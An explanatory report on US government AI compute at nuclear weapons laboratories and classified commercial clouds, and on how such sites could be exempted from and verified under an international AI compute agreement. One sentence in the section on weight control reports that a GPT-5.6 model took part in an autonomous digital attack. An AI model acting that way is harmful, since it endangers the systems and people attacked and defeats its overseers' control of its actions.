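# Government-owned classified supercomputers and classified commercial clouds as exempt sites under an AI agreement

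## What are the two arrangements, and what would it mean to exempt them?

The United States government runs advanced AI models on secret data at two kinds of site. It owns supercomputers at the laboratories that design and maintain its nuclear weapons, and it rents capacity in classified cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that a commercial cloud company operates for secret government work, apart from its public cloud. If states agreed to limit or monitor the computing behind AI, the United States would probably ask to exempt some of this military and intelligence computing. How far the other parties could accept that would depend partly on who owns the site, who works there, what goes in and out, and how much of this an outsider could confirm.

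Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico keeps its supercomputers in a single 44,000-square-foot room. When Joshua Keating visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the room held six machines and had space for two more. One of the six, Venado, consists of dozens of eight-foot-tall cabinets. In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived with an armed escort, carrying a model for Venado to run in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identifies the model as o3. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network the same year. Scientists now query the model from their desktops as they would any chatbot, though Venado has no connection to the wider internet.

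In a classified commercial cloud, an agency rents servers from a company instead of buying its own machines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers its Top Secret cloud from several regions some distance apart, with "complete physical and network isolation" and support staff who are US citizens with security clearances. An agency can rent hundreds or thousands of servers within minutes, according to AWS, and gives them back when the work is done. The customers include the intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense, civilian departments, research centres and some private firms. Amazon plans to give them wider access to commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Claude.

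### Training a model and running one

A model of this sort is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, chips pass enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new request, which anyone with the file and suitable chips can do.

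Both activities use compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, on which AI depends. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is a total:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A thousand of the same chips would reach that total in 1,000 days. A rule about speed therefore restricts the hardware at a site, whereas a rule about totals restricts how much its owner uses that hardware over time. Since chips differ widely in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia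 H100 chips that would do the same work.

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one for a modest number of users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold for large-scale AI work at thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, to track what developers near the frontier use. A site well below that size could not train a leading model in reasonable time, but it could run one someone else had trained. Baker and colleagues concede that their methods mostly do not cover small-scale use, and that it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

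Both arrangements could be used to train models as well as run them. Los Alamos's announcement for Venado covers running OpenAI's models, but in an August 2026 fact sheet the laboratory also proposes using its experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models" of its own (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Amazon's planned expansion for government customers includes one service for training and customising models and another for deploying them.

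### Air gaps, secrets and owners

Both kinds of site rely on an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the public internet. AIwire (2017) used the term in that sense for Amazon's first Top Secret region, which opened in 2014. An air-gapped machine can still be connected to other networks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons stockpile, says researchers at all of its laboratories share Venado (NNSA 2025), and Amazon sells dedicated lines from a customer's own premises into its Top Secret cloud. People can also carry files across an air gap by hand.

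The two American classification levels that matter most for these sites are Secret and Top Secret. Information is Secret if its release could be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage would be exceptionally grave. Amazon keeps separate cloud regions for the two levels. Information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, a category based on the Atomic Energy Act rather than the president's general orders on secrecy. This category is separate from the levels, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. Whichever of these rules apply, a foreign inspector under an AI agreement would have none of the clearances that people need to work inside either kind of site.

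The weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, which has Venado, Lawrence Livermore, which has El Capitan, and Sandia. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists both machines as able to simulate nuclear reactions and the effects of weapons. The laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated, which means the government owns the site and the machines, while a contractor employs the staff and runs the site day to day. Most of the people who run Venado, like those who run a commercial cloud region, are therefore not civil servants. A laboratory differs from a cloud region in who owns the machines and in whether the operator also runs a large commercial business on similar equipment.

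Even that difference is not clear-cut. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia built Venado with the laboratory, and the model on it came from OpenAI. AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017) described the original Top Secret cloud region as an "on-premises environment" for the intelligence agencies, which normally means that it is on the customer's property rather than the vendor's. The government also does not always have a region to itself, since AWS now opens its Secret cloud to private organisations with the right clearances.

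### What an agreement might limit

Agreements between states to limit AI compute exist so far only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Most focus on chips because frontier training requires large numbers of them, and they are physical, countable and made by very few manufacturers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy (UN Scientific Advisory Board, *Verification of Frontier AI*).

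A proposal might cap the total FLOP of a training run, limit how many chips or how much computing speed anyone may assemble without supervision, or restrict uses. Baker and colleagues list a limit on frontier models that specialise in military purposes as one conceivable rule. They add that small models may often be enough for a narrow military task, in which case a rule about large-scale compute would not cover it.

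States have several reasons to want part of their compute exempted. The most obvious is that they want to do what the agreement restricts, because they believe a larger or more specialised model would help their forces or weapons designers. A state that fully intends to comply may also want an exemption because it fears exposing secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where physical inspections and chip tracking risk leaking other secrets. Existing American sites do not fit that advice well. Sandia runs supercomputers in a building on Kirtland Air Force Base, as Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reported in May 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as a site's location or capacity, could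 reveal something of strategic value.

Strict proposals make the problem harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would require parties to accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips in declared clusters are used. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to power off the hardware, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. Without an exemption for its weapons laboratory, a government would have to either open the machine room to foreign scrutiny or shut the machines down. A nuclear-armed state would very likely ask for an exception before signing.

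### Limits, declaration and inspection

An exemption can release a site from the limits, the declaration or the inspection. In the declaration, a state formally tells the other parties which sites and how many chips it has, and which of them it claims as exempt. The draft treaty links these duties by having verification take place at the declared clusters, to ensure that nobody uses the chips there for prohibited activities such as large-scale training. Negotiators could still exempt a site from one duty while keeping it bound by the others.

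Suppose an agreement caps training runs at a set number of FLOP, requires each party to list every site above a certain size, and sends inspectors to the listed sites. A laboratory exempt only from the cap could train a model as large as its machines allow, but it would still be listed and inspected. Inspectors would count the chips, check that none had been added or removed without notice, and check that no outside developer was using the laboratory to escape the cap.

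If the site is exempt only from inspection, the cap still applies and the site is still on the list, but no foreigner can go in. The other parties depend on what the host chooses to show them and on national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching from outside, such as satellites. These can reveal a large data centre by its conspicuous cooling equipment, but Baker and colleagues point out that it is much harder to learn how the owner uses a data centre than to locate it.

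A site left off the list would still be bound by the cap on paper, but it would tend to escape inspection as well as declaration, because routine inspectors have no reason to visit a place that nobody has told them about. The exemption would also make violations elsewhere harder to identify. Baker and colleagues split the verifier's work into confirming that declared compute is used as its owner claims and confirming that no undeclared compute exists. Once some undeclared sites are lawful, a party that discovers an unexplained data centre cannot tell whether it is a violation or an exempt site, and the accused state can always claim it is exempt. A compromise is possible, for instance declaring a total without addresses.

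The exemption a state needs depends on its motive. A state that wants to protect its secrets could obey the cap and list its sites, and would need an exemption only from inspection, perhaps only from the most intrusive parts. A state that wants to train a bigger military model needs an exemption from the cap, and might in principle accept inspectors in return. Negotiators who treat "the military exemption" as a single exemption could easily grant more than either state needs.

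### The tests for an exempt site

How well a site could contain an exemption comes down to three tests.

- To fence off exempt compute is to bound it so that chips, models and work cannot pass unnoticed between it and the compute under the agreement.
- To declare it is to tell the other parties which sites and how many chips the exemption covers, precisely enough that they could later show the statement to be false.
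- To verify it is to give the other parties evidence, which does not rest on the owner's word, that the declaration is true and remains true.

Fencing off an exempt site means controlling both what leaves it and what enters it. Engineers could train a model on exempt chips, carry it out on a storage device and run it in an ordinary data centre. A company might also use a government contract to move a forbidden training run on to exempt chips. Physical isolation helps with some of this, but an air gap is designed to keep secrets from leaking out, and its guards work for the state that holds the exemption. The other parties would need a boundary that they also had reason to trust.

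The test of declaration is whether a site's owner could make a definite and lasting statement about its compute if the parties required one, so it applies even to a site that an agreement excuses from declaring. The answer depends on whether the exempt compute has a stable boundary and a stable quantity, and on whether that quantity is itself secret.

Inspectors may be able to verify what they need to without unrestricted access to a site. Arms-control negotiators use the term "managed access" for inspections under rules that let the host hide its secrets, for example by covering equipment, while still showing inspectors what they need to confirm. Such a visit might let inspectors count chips without seeing what the chips are computing.

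A good result on one test does not make up for a bad one on another. Baker and colleagues observe that, in verification generally, a party intent on cheating will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the weakest check largely determines the strength of the whole. Other parties would remain uncertain if a site had a well-guarded boundary but an unknown number of chips, or an exact declaration that nobody could check.

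An exemption can also grow after the parties sign. NNSA (2026) has announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, and Amazon plans nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for government customers, though that figure covers unclassified regions as well as classified ones. Owners can also add computing power without any new building by replacing old chips with the same number of faster ones. Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis on the possibility that the compute needed for a dangerous capability will fall over time. If it does, exempt chips that were too few to matter at signing could be enough for that capability some years later, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

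## What runs on the weapons laboratories' supercomputers?

Venado, which has OpenAI's o3 installed, is the clearest public case of a weapons laboratory's machine running a closed commercial model, meaning one whose developer does not release the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a laboratory can download and run them without asking anyone. Lawrence Livermore offers its scientists open-weight models for secret work and has no publicly announced equivalent of the o3 installation. An exemption for "the laboratories' AI" would therefore cover machines with different kinds of models under different kinds of control, as well as some machines that do little AI work.

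### How o3 came to Venado

Venado spent its first year on unclassified research. The laboratory opened it on 15 April 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*, 2024), and scientists were soon training their own models on it, before OpenAI's arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes one that predicts how materials break. Most earlier scientific models had fewer than a million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and researchers had to retrain them for each new material. The largest version on Venado had 3 billion parameters and could handle five materials, including steel, tungsten and PBX, a type of explosive. That is small for a language model, and the team found that versions with only millions of parameters sometimes did well enough.

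OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced the company's agreement with the laboratories on 30 January 2025. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on the Venado supercomputer for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) also named both companies as deploying the model, but neither company's share of the work is public. Microsoft was OpenAI's preferred supplier of computing infrastructure at the time, but it did not supply the chips in this case because Venado belongs to the government.

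Most of the uses that OpenAI listed were civilian, such as basic physics, treating disease and protecting the power grid. It dealt separately with nuclear security, a "highly consequential" use that it would review carefully. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said more directly that it would move Venado to a secure, classified network and use the models there for national security research. The two organisations had already worked together on tests of whether OpenAI's models could help someone make a biological weapon.

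The weights arrived in May 2025. Vox reports that they travelled in locked briefcases under armed escort. Los Alamos's announcements don't describe the transport, so this detail rests on one reporter's account, published almost a year later by a company that discloses a partnership agreement with OpenAI. The account is plausible because model weights take up little physical space. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would occupy two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The guards protected OpenAI's property as much as the laboratory's, because anyone who copied the file on the way could have run o3 outside the company's control.

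Sources disagree about when Venado changed networks. On 15 May 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote of the machine "as it moves to a classified network", and Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, said the move had happened quickly. On 28 August, the laboratory announced that the move had taken place "earlier this year". Vox dates it to August and says scientists initially used the system for many kinds of research. The laboratory was closer to the event, and its May statement is hard to reconcile with a move that began only in August. Both accounts could be right if staff started the work in May and opened the machine to weapons research in August, though nobody has publicly explained it that way. If Vox's date is correct, o3 spent about three months on a machine not yet on the classified network. OpenAI might then have been able to send the weights electronically,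 and the briefcases would have been a precaution against theft.

The public announcement came on 28 August 2025. Los Alamos named the model as o3, but NNSA's otherwise almost identical notice referred only to "o-series reasoning models". Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computing resource of this kind.

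### What the scientists do with it

Los Alamos gave plutonium ageing as its first example of Venado's new work. The explosive core of a nuclear weapon, called the pit, contains plutonium, whose radioactive decay slowly damages the metal's structure. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so to judge whether an old pit would still work, the laboratories have to rely on records of more than a thousand past tests, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulation.

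Neither Los Alamos nor NNSA has explained what o3 contributes to such a study. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, mentioned three general uses of AI: analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better. Los Alamos also named guardrails against biological threats as a subject for Venado. Researchers told Vox that they increasingly use AI to propose new compounds or materials for testing, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, hoped it would take over writing code.

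Accounts of Venado tend to confuse the chatbot with the machine's older job, physics simulation, in which a program calculates how materials move and heat up under stress. Grider was describing such simulations when he told Vox that his staff can take a simulated weapon, give it "the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways. A scientist might ask o3 to write part of a simulation program or interpret its output, but the simulation does not need a language model. Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, also suggested that AI could help find a safer explosive or make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is what o3 "might actually be working on". That is a reasonable guess, but Lang was talking about what AI tools in general could do in future.

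The model has wide but probably not complete access to the laboratory's secrets. According to Vox, it can access some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons. The same machine room contains magnetic tapes with data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. A person would have to load such data before any program on Venado could use it.

Grider said demand for o3 among scientists was overwhelming from the start, and that it surprised him "how fast people became dependent on it". Los Alamos has not said how many people use o3 or what share of Venado's chips serve it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the machine runs AI rather than ordinary simulation on a typical day.

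Venado's hardware specifications are public. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a general-purpose Nvidia processor with an Nvidia Hopper graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. It also has 920 Grace CPU superchips, which have general-purpose processors but no GPU. Vox reports the combined total of 3,480 superchips. The relevant figure for an AI agreement is 2,560, and a declaration that counted every superchip would overstate the machine's AI chips by 36 per cent. The clusters that train leading models have far more GPUs than Venado.

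The division between AI and other work inside these machines can also change fast. ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI* reports that Los Alamos has moved seven production clusters, with a total of more than 11,000 nodes (individual servers), to new management software. The laboratory said one advantage for AI work is that staff can quickly swap the operating system on part of a cluster. An inspector who learned that a cluster was running simulations in the morning would not know what it was running by the evening, although nodes without GPUs would still be poorly suited to training a large model.

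### Whether a newer model has replaced o3

Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI appears to have announced a successor to o3 on Venado, and in April 2026 Vox still described o3 as the model OpenAI had installed. This is weak evidence that o3 is still there, because the laboratory does not have to announce a change on a classified machine. The 2025 agreement also committed OpenAI to a family of models rather than one version, so it allowed the model to change.

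Government users outside the classified networks have access to newer models than o3. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations. The service is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services for security. Agencies can use new models over a network once OpenAI releases them on the service. If Venado still runs o3, the scientists with the most sensitive data are using a model more than a year older than the one available to officials doing routine work.

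The method of updating Venado is not public either. Because of the air gap, OpenAI cannot send it a new version over the internet. Somebody could bring another set of drives, as in May 2025, or the laboratory could copy a file onto its classified network through a controlled transfer point. Both methods require the laboratory's staff to accept and install the file, so the laboratory could log the date of each installation and who handled it if an agreement required this.

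### El Capitan

No published source shows a closed model from a frontier AI company running on El Capitan, although commentators often name it together with Venado and both machines do secret weapons work. One may be running there without any announcement. The public evidence shows only that Livermore offers AI models on its classified systems and that the ones it has described are open-weight.

El Capitan, like Venado, started outside the classified network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivered its main computing hardware in the spring of 2024, and the laboratory accepted the finished system that October. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that users ran unclassified programs on it until it moved to the classified environment in March 2025, a date that is not in dispute. Its chips are AMD's MI300A, which combine a general-purpose processor and a GPU in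 one package, so a company whose software ran only on Nvidia hardware would have to adapt it to run there.

El Capitan's main work is simulation, but its builders also prepared it for AI. The acceptance tests included a program for training neural networks and a longer list of physics codes covering fluids, molecules, radiation and climate. Livermore's engineers also adapted the software that starts large jobs so that it suits AI work. Without that tool, thousands of nodes would search the same file system for the same program files at once and slow each other down. These preparations show that El Capitan can train and run AI models, but how much of its time goes to either is not public.

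The best account of what Livermore offers its users is Westlund (2026), in *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, a presentation that the laboratory's computing centre gave to outside reviewers in April 2026. Westlund sets out several ways for a scientist to use a language model:

- Commercial models from leading companies, which the scientist reaches through a government-approved service. The computing centre provides each user with $500 a year for this and restricts it to controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.
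- An open-weight model that the computing centre hosts on its own hardware. Users pay nothing, and it is available on the unclassified networks and on the classified side.
- A model that users choose and host for themselves on the laboratory's machines.

The computing centre also gives users hardware and software to train models or fine-tune them on the laboratory's own data. Fine-tuning means briefly training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data.

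On this evidence, a Livermore scientist cannot send a classified question to the commercial service. The remaining choices are the hosted open-weight model, the scientist's own model, or o3 on Venado, which Livermore's researchers share. The hosted model may not run on El Capitan. Westlund says the model is on the classified side, as El Capitan is, but does not name the machine that serves it.

A diagram in the presentation of tools that can work together includes the labels "o3" and "OpenAI API", but neither is evidence that OpenAI's weights are on El Capitan. The diagram does not show which network they are on. "o3" might refer to the copy on Venado or to the commercial version available for unclassified work. "OpenAI API" might mean OpenAI's own service, or only the format OpenAI devised for sending requests to a model, which many other software developers have adopted.

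### Mission, Vision and Lynx

The two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos are called Mission and Vision. The Department of Energy first announced them in October 2025 (Bennet 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*), and NNSA gave further details in July 2026. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which has a newer generation of processors and GPUs than Venado's. They are meant to run conventional simulations together with "agentic" AI, meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. NNSA's announcement does not give the number of chips in each machine.

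Neither machine was in service by the summer of 2026, although Vox had reported in April that the laboratory planned to debut both that summer. In July, NNSA gave a more specific schedule. Only a first server, with the new general-purpose processor, was due at Los Alamos that summer for testing, and full deployment would follow in 2027 and 2028. ExecutiveGov gives 2027 for Mission and 2028 for Vision. Los Alamos had said in August 2025 that it would install a machine for basic scientific research in 2026. If it meant Vision, full deployment has slipped by about two years.

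Mission is probably the classified machine of the two, judging by their names and the reason for ordering a pair. Vox reports that one is for weapons research and the other for "less classified scientific work", but neither Vox nor NNSA's July announcement specifies which is which. Venado's move to the classified network cut off several research projects, which Vox gives as a large part of the case for the new machines. One of them would restore the open research capacity that the laboratory lost.

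Both Venado and El Capitan did unclassified work before they moved to classified work, which is a reason for caution about any machine's initial label. Los Alamos says it always planned to move Venado, but Chadwick also said that the pace of AI brought the move forward. If Vision opened as a civilian research machine in 2028, a party to an agreement would want to know whether the laboratory had similar plans for it, and whether the exemption would apply to it after a move.

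Lynx, at Livermore, is a much smaller system. Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* describes 952 nodes of Dell servers with general-purpose Intel Xeon processors, connected by a network from Cornelis. Lynx helps maintain the nuclear stockpile and will run some classified work. Matt Leininger, a senior computing strategist at the laboratory, said that simulation would be its "bread and butter" and that staff were still working out how to fit AI into it.

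The published description of Lynx mentions no GPUs. If it has none, the cluster could run small models slowly but would be little use for training a large one. A state might still want to exempt it, because inspectors who saw its files could learn about the stockpile. Negotiators could let the United States keep such a machine closed to inspectors without weakening an AI agreement much, if there were some way to confirm that nobody later filled it with AI chips.

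### Who controls the weights inside a laboratory

Since the delivery, at least two copies of o3's weights have existed, one on Venado and the original at OpenAI. Neither party has published the contract, so it is unclear whether the laboratory may copy the weights to another machine, fine-tune the model on its own data, or keep the weights after the agreement ends.

It is easier to establish who physically controls the model. The contractor Triad National Security runs Los Alamos for NNSA, so its staff work closest to the machine and anything connected to it. OpenAI cannot switch the model off from outside and would need the laboratory's cooperation to remove the model file. It is less certain who looks after the model day to day. OpenAI promised "consultations on AI safety" from its researchers with security clearances, which sounds like advice to the people running the system, but its engineers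 may also help maintain it.

OpenAI has also lost most of its usual ability to see how people use its model. Requests to a commercial chatbot go over the internet to servers that the developer or its cloud supplier runs, so the developer can keep records, look for misuse and suspend accounts, within the limits of its customer contracts. A request to o3 on Venado stays on the government's classified networks. Staff at OpenAI's headquarters cannot see it unless the laboratory releases it, which the laboratory would normally have no authority to do for work on weapons design.

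OpenAI said it would apply "careful and selective review of use cases" to nuclear security work. Such a review can examine a project's purpose thoroughly, because a cleared researcher can read the plan and ask questions before work begins, but it does not require anyone to read what scientists later type. Whether OpenAI's cleared staff ever see records of use is not public. If they do, they could not share what they learned with uncleared colleagues, let alone with a foreign inspector.

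OpenAI keeps some influence over the model after delivering the weights, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and that training stays in the weights wherever they go. Developers often add separate programs that screen requests and answers, and OpenAI may have delivered some of those too. But a customer that holds the weights on its own machine could leave out the screening programs or fine-tune the model to refuse less, so OpenAI depends on the contract and on the laboratory's good faith. There is no public sign that Los Alamos has taken either step.

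Faults also take longer to correct in a copy that the company doesn't host. If a company finds a dangerous fault in a model it hosts, it can change the model or add a safeguard for all its users at once. For a copy inside Venado, it would have to prepare a new file, get it to the laboratory and persuade the staff to install it. Kelley notes that the GPT-5.6 models reached government users only weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous digital attack. A model on an isolated machine, however, has no route to attack anything on the internet.

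If Los Alamos fine-tuned o3 on weapons data, the new weights could retain some information from that data, and a skilled user might be able to extract it. The laboratory would have to treat the weights as a nuclear secret, and OpenAI could not take the fine-tuned model away to study it or test its safety. The same holds for any model that a laboratory trains from scratch on such data.

Livermore needs no such negotiation for its open-weight models. The laboratory can inspect, alter and copy the weights, subject only to the terms of a public licence, and the developer may never learn that the laboratory is using them. Nobody needs to guard the weights in transit, because they are already public. The other parties to an agreement could download the same model and test what it can do, though their results might not apply to a version the laboratory had altered. They could not examine o3's weights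 unless OpenAI or the government let them.

Los Alamos's arrangement with OpenAI gives the other parties one possible source of evidence outside the laboratory. OpenAI could tell them which model it delivered and when, and its records would show how much compute it used to train the model. But to learn what the laboratory did with Venado's chips afterwards, which OpenAI could not tell them, they would need evidence from the machine or the people who run it.

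## What runs in the classified commercial clouds?

In a classified cloud region, a company owns the machines and agencies pay to use them, whereas OpenAI gave Los Alamos a model to run on a government machine. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the military was using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for classified work and had almost finished removing Anthropic's Claude. A developer can keep more control over a model in these clouds than OpenAI kept at Los Alamos, but how much depends on its contract.

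### Amazon's classified regions

Amazon has two Top Secret regions and two Secret ones. The first Top Secret region opened in 2014 and the first Secret region in 2017. The newest, Secret-West, opened in October 2025. AWS (2025) says it was built to be closer to users in the western United States and to let their work continue if the other Secret region fails. Each region has several "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a fault in one zone does not stop the others. An exemption for "Amazon's Secret cloud" would therefore cover several buildings in different parts of the country.

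AWS builds and runs these data centres to Intelligence Community Directives, the rules that the Director of National Intelligence sets for the spy agencies. Clouds that serve military customers must also follow rules set by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), regardless of who owns the equipment. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a company that operates a cloud service for an agency is essentially a contractor running an information system on the agency's behalf. The contractor that runs Los Alamos has a similar role, but a cloud company normally uses its own machines.

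Cloud companies sometimes run their servers in a building owned by another company. DISA gives the example of one company selling an application that runs on a second company's servers in a third company's data centre. Each of the three has to meet the rules that apply to it. A frontier model could reach the military in the same way, with separate firms developing the model, running the cloud and owning the data centre.

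DISA first assesses a commercial service and grants it a provisional authorisation. The official responsible for each military system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk of running that system on the service. The authorisation covers only that service, not the whole company or the building. DISA can revoke it if the company stops meeting its security duties, though DISA regards this as an extreme measure.

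AWS's recruitment page *Security on a global scale* describes a team of cleared Amazon staff, called Amazon Dedicated Cloud, that develops tools and installs them on the air-gapped networks.

### Impact Levels 6 and 7

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Levels 2 to 5 are for unclassified information, from material cleared for public release to unclassified data in national security systems. Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret, and both of Amazon's Secret regions have services authorised at that level.

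A Level 6 service must run on dedicated cloud infrastructure in buildings approved for classified work, according to DISA's August 2025 wording, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025). Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* adds, from DISA's guide, that the cloud must be a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. This applies both to the servers that process and store data and to the "management plane", the software the cloud company uses to start machines, allocate them to customers and watch for faults. An engineer in Amazon's public cloud business therefore cannot log in to a Level 6 region over the company's ordinary network.

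"Impact Level 7" has no equivalent definition. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) excludes missions above Secret, which it leaves to other department policies. DISA points users to cloud services that the intelligence community has approved. Negotiators who wanted to exempt "Level 7 systems" would have to write their own definition of the term.

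The management software has to be inside the closed network, so the company needs a working copy of its cloud there. AWSInsider described Amazon's first Top Secret region as essentially a replica of its public cloud platform. The copy falls behind unless someone keeps bringing in new software. AWS opened a version of its online software marketplace inside the Secret region with 170 products from 30 vendors, and each product had to be brought in from outside the network. A commercial AI model has to be brought in the same way.

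AWS describes both its Secret region and its Top Secret regions as air-gapped, and says none of them has a route to the public internet. However, heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* uses "air-gapped" only for the Top Secret regions.

### Many agencies in one pool

DISA defines cloud computing as access to a shared pool of computing resources. The definition excludes hardware that an organisation assembles for its own use, so Venado does not count as a cloud, no matter how many scientists use it.

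The Level 6 rules require only "virtual" separation between federal agencies that use the same cloud, which means that software keeps their data apart but they may share physical machines. An Army office could release servers in the morning and the State Department could be using them by the afternoon. The rules require physical separation only between federal customers and outsiders, such as the general public or state governments.

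ITPro's *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region* reported that Amazon's Secret cloud was open from the start to government bodies outside the intelligence community, provided they had access to Secret networks and their own contracts. AWS now also admits cleared private organisations through Secret Cloud for Industry, which includes AI and high-performance computing. It is unclear whether these firms use the same servers as the agencies. The rule on physical separation might require separate servers, or it might allow sharing if a contractor working on a federal project counts as part of that agency's mission.

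A cloud region's shared pool of chips makes it hard to assign particular chips to a purpose. At a weapons laboratory, the exempt chips would be those in a particular machine. In a cloud region, the chips that run a military AI model this week may process a civilian department's records next week, so an exemption limited to military or intelligence work would cover them only some of the time.

### Microsoft, Oracle and Google

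Microsoft's Secret-level cloud is similar to Amazon's. It has three regions more than 500 miles apart, which cleared US citizens operate and which connect directly to SIPRNet. Oracle (2026) counts ten regions dedicated to the US government and its customers, including unclassified ones. Some of the ten serve Top Secret work and Special Access Programs, which require specific approval for access even from people with the right clearance. Oracle emphasises that the department can run any model on its cloud.

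Google differs most from Amazon in where it can put the hardware. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists approvals for its ordinary cloud at Levels 2, 4 and 5, but none at Level 6. Google also sells an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud that a customer can keep in its own data centre. If the military runs Gemini models this way, the machines may be in a government building with government guards, while Google supplies the software.

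A site of that kind falls between a weapons laboratory and Amazon's regions, because the host could control physical access, as Los Alamos does, while the service on the machines is commercial. The military also has its own cloud services, such as Stratus, and DISA approves these through a separate process. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "Level 6" whether a model runs in a company's building or the government's.

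### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks in early 2026 as part of Maven, a set of military software tools from Palantir. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", and in March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American firm. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) traces the origins of the dispute. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full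 court to rehear that case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing likely. The Pentagon can meanwhile keep excluding Claude from its contracts.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

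OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, while the department's relations with Anthropic were breaking down. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already each had a prototype contract worth up to $200 million, and that those prototypes became the basis of the tools on the classified networks.

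OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) calls the arrangement "cloud-only" and says the company will not put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone or vehicle. OpenAI argues that its models therefore could not power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. However, a weapon with a reliable connection could take instructions from a distant data centre. OpenAI also relies on its contract and its safeguards.

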